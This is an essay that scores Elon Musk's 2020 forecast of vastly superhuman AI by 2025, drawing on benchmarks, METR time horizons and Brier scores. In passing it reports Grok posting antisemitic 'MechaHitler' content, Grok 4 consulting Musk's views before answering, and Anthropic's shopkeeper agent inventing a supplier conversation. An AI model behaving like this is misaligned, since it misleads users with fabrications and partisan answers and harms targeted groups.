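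By July 2025, AI was not better than every individual person at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some teenagers were better at olympiad mathematics, one of AI's best subjects, and experienced programmers were better at working on their own projects. Since AI was not better across nearly all tasks, it was not vastly better either. Musk's forecast was therefore false on both reasonable readings of his words.

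A defender of the forecast could make a good case that Musk's error was small. On the day Grok 4 launched, Alan D. Thompson, writing as lifearchitect (2025) in *The Memo*, judged that Grok 4 Heavy "should be considered proto-ASI" (artificial superintelligence), assuming that its scores were genuine, though "proto" implies that superintelligence itself had not arrived. One system could now make a fair attempt at questions in a hundred disciplines, which no human can do. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so the remaining weaknesses did not look permanent. On this view, Musk was nearly right about something that most experts in 2020 had placed decades away.

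The word "vastly" is enough to argue that the forecast failed. To be vastly smarter than humans, AI had to far outperform the best of them at almost everything, and it had not done so even in the mathematics contest where it won gold. Few people seem to have revisited the forecast when it expired. The anonymously written website Boys Who Cried AI did, and marks it as incorrect because AI beat people on many narrow benchmarks without surpassing any single human across arbitrary tasks. An anonymous verdict carries no authority, but the reason fits the evidence. The site classifies the forecast as one about AGI, which is a lower standard than being vastly smarter than humans.

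### "Unstable or weird"

Musk also told Dowd that things would "get unstable or weird", and several events of 2025 were weird. On 8 July, the day before Grok 4's launch, the version of Grok that answers users on Musk's social network X posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, restricted the account and removed an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect statements. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's own opinions before answering questions about abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

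Anthropic's shopkeeper also behaved strangely. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Dowd (2025) gives another example in *If you’re not worried about AI, time to take another look*. She writes that she was startled by Grok's "companions", one of them an anime girl in a corset who said people took her for 16.

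"Unstable" is harder to support, since none of this upset the economy or a government. The odd behaviour of 2025 also came largely from AI's defects, whereas Musk was telling Dowd what would follow from AI being vastly smarter than humans. Musk himself attributed the antisemitic posts to Grok having been too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

It is hard to think of a plausible 2025 that would have contradicted the phrase. Musk did not say how weird things would get, or compared with what, and he was speaking during a pandemic. If AI progress had stopped at GPT-3, people would still have found bizarre uses for it. Even the most obvious match for Musk's words had a precedent in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after it praised Hitler on Twitter.

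## How large the error was

AI was still not vastly smarter than humans in December 2026, so Musk's forecast was at least sixteen months too early. Nobody can yet say how many years too early it was. He has given several new dates since 2020.

### Musk's dates from 2014 to 2026

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Something dangerous happens because of AI | 2019 to 2024 |
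| June 2017 | AI outperforms people at every task | 2030 to 2040 |
| July 2020 | AI is vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
| April 2024 | AI's total "sentient compute" exceeds all humans | 2029 |
| January 2026 | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| January 2026 | AI is smarter than all of humanity collectively | Early 2031 |
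| July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About mid-2031 |
| August 2026 | AI can do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |

Musk's 2014 warning is too vague to score. Chirinos (2022), in *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future*, reports that Musk gave humanity five to ten years until something dangerous happened, and almost any accident or fraud involving AI might count. The date he gave in 2017 is much clearer, because he was replying to the survey by Grace and colleagues. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a blog post published that month by the research project REINS, describes the event as AI outperforming humans on every task, which the surveyed researchers expected around 2060. Musk thought it was "probably closer to 2030 to 2040", arguing that 2060 "would be a linear extrapolation" and that progress is exponential.

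Accounts of the 2022 forecast differ slightly. Marcus took Musk to mean that AGI would arrive in 2029 or earlier, while Morris writes that Musk did not expect "full" AGI until 2029.

Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Musk at length from April 2024. Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He then said that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years. Morris restated this as AI being smarter than every human on earth, but Marcus said he didn't understand the claim and asked what "sentient compute" was.

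At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of the year, and "no later than next year", according to ANI's *Musk Predicts AI Smarter Than All Humans in 5 Years at Davos* (2026). He was more tentative in July, when he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years and called this a guess (transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* keeps the "may", but the description of the video says he expects it. The August prediction was a post on X.

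### Whether the date always recedes

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) accuses Musk of repeating old predictions "with the dates quietly moved back". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) makes much the same complaint. In May 2024 a Google product head asked Musk how long until AGI, and he replied "Next year". By late 2025 he was saying that xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026.

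The charge that Musk's dates keep moving back has been fair since April 2024. In April 2024, January 2026 and July 2026, he put AI that outdoes all of humanity five years away, so the date moved back by about 27 months in 27 months. His date for AI that outdoes any one person has slipped almost as fast, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, if his August post is about the same event. Marcus treats it as the same, though the match isn't exact because Musk now leaves out anything that "requires shaping atoms". Still, AI that was superhuman at every digital task would surely count as smarter than any one person.

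The pattern was different before 2024. Between 2017 and 2020, Musk moved his date at least five years closer and made the target harder. In 2022 he gave a later date for an easier target, and in 2024 he moved the date from 2029 to the end of 2025. If he had only wanted to keep his predictions too far off to check, he would not have moved the date closer twice.

Money may explain some of this. Marcus says that Musk's misses always help his share price, and Gizmodo points out that xAI, which Musk announced in July 2023, was raising $20 billion to $30 billion a year by Musk's own account. His date for human-level AI came more than three years closer after he had an AI company to finance, which hints at a financial motive. But xAI did not exist in 2020, so it can't explain the forecast to Dowd.

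Musk extrapolates curves, so if a curve reaches its target in 2025 and the target hasn't been met, something was wrong with the curve. Repeating "five years" would be right each time if the breakthrough were equally likely to come in any year, whatever had happened so far, because the expected wait would then stay the same until it came. In 2024 Musk said that the computers dedicated to AI were growing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. He had named no quantity in 2020, and he still gave no estimate of how much computing a mind smarter than any human would need.

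Two of Musk's deadlines, July 2025 and the end of 2025, have clearly passed unmet. He in effect conceded the second at Davos, three weeks after it expired, when he spoke of AI smarter than any human as still to come. He gave The Economist a different account of his record, saying, "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass." The date he gave in 2017, which he dropped within three years, has not yet passed and may turn out to be his most accurate.

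### Marcus's million dollars

Marcus had already tried in 2022 to get Musk to bet on AGI. When Musk made his prediction for the end of 2025, Marcus offered him a million dollars that it would fail. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, offered to raise the stake to $10 million, and Marcus offered Musk the larger bet in an open letter the next day. Marcus made another million-dollar offer over the prediction of August 2026. According to Marcus, Musk answered neither.

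Marcus would have won the first bet, going by what Musk said at Davos. Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubted himself, because he would have had to agree with Marcus on a test for "smarter than any one human", and the money can't have tempted him. The Economist reports that he was briefly the world's first trillionaire in June 2026. A million dollars was then the same share of his wealth as ten cents is of $100,000. On the other hand, he could easily have afforded to lose that much.

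### What AI could do sixteen months later

When the five years ran out, the longest time horizon METR had measured was Grok 4's, at 1 hour 50 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a fifteenfold increase, but the two figures come from somewhat different tests because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime.

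The growth rate is better established than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the true figure could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

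AI advanced even further in mathematics. In July 2025, neither OpenAI's system nor DeepMind's could score a point on the hardest problem in a school contest. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed it. General news outlets covered the result, including Euronews in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

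The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence so far for Musk's side, because no mathematician had managed one in 167 years. However, MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that an expert with AI can do what no expert had done alone, but it doesn't show that the expert was unnecessary.

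Models were much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. They asked experienced researchers to score the proposals, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They then used the scores that researchers felt strongly about to build 92 pairs, each with a better and a worse proposal. They estimate that a human researcher would pick the proposal labelled better 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

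TASTE is awkward evidence against Musk because it treats the researchers' opinion as the right answer, so a machine with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Still, a better judge ought to agree with experts on the easy pairs, and 60 per cent is not far above guessing.

Other tests gave similar results, with some exceptions. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI can be very good at working out how to approach a problem that somebody else supplies. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the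 best experts' scores with less than half the computation, though the margin of error runs from a small advantage to a more than fourfold one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

AI models also fell short at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

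By December 2026, AI was probably better than a typical person at most intellectual tasks, a claim that had been about half true in July 2025. If that was all Musk meant, his forecast was off by little more than a year. AI was still not better than every individual at nearly all intellectual tasks, because safety researchers and Epoch AI's staff could beat it at parts of their own jobs. It was far ahead of people in some areas, but not in almost all of them.

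### Scoring the forecast by distance

The error can't yet be measured in years because nobody knows when AI will become vastly smarter than humans. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. Her median forecast in 2020, for a different target, was about 2050. Progress could also stall for a decade.

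If AI became vastly smarter than humans in 2028, a date chosen only for illustration, Musk's date of 2025 would be off by 3 years and Irpan's 2020 median of 2045 would be off by 17. Musk's date would be closer than Irpan's if the event happened any time before 2035, the midpoint between the two. Because Musk said "less than five years", 3 years is the smallest error his wording allows in this example.

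The comparison is loose because Irpan was forecasting AI that could do nearly all economically valuable work, much of which is physical. AI might become vastly smarter than people before robots can install a kitchen, or it might do nearly all paid work without being vastly smarter than people. In either case, the 17 years would not fairly measure Irpan's own error.

### Scoring it by probability

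The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Musk gave no probability, so any score for him rests on an assumption. If he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by July 2025, his score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Someone who gave it 5 per cent would score 0.0025. Musk also scores badly under other assumptions, with 0.30 at 55 per cent and 0.90 at 95 per cent.

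The doubter therefore does much better by Brier score but much worse by distance. The Brier score on this question depends only on what had happened by July 2025, regardless of whether AI was then three years or three hundred years from being vastly smarter than humans. The REINS blogger thought there would always be tasks that people did better, and listed "understanding mathematics" among the things that computers of the present kind would never do. Anyone who held that view would have given Musk's forecast no chance and received a perfect Brier score of 0.

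Measuring the error by distance has the opposite fault, because it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Someone who picked 2025 at random would score the same as Musk.

A later deadline would also reverse the Brier scores. With the illustrative date still 2028, the question would be whether AI would be vastly smarter than humans by the end of that year. Musk must have thought this at least as likely as the same outcome by 2025, so his assumed probability is at least 80 per cent. A doubter with a median of 2045 who, like Irpan, gave only a 10 per cent chance by 2035 would have given at most 10 per cent by 2028.

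| Illustrative forecaster | Distance from 2028 | Brier score, "by July 2025" | Brier score, "by the end of 2028" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, at 80% for 2025 | 3 years | 0.64 | 0.04 or less |
| Doubter, at 5% for 2025 | 17 years | 0.0025 | 0.81 or more |

All of this is based on a single event, and a forecaster who says 80 per cent should expect to be wrong one time in five. But Musk's score of 0.64 is hard to put down to bad luck, because his prediction for the end of 2025 also failed, as did several of his dates for self-driving cars.
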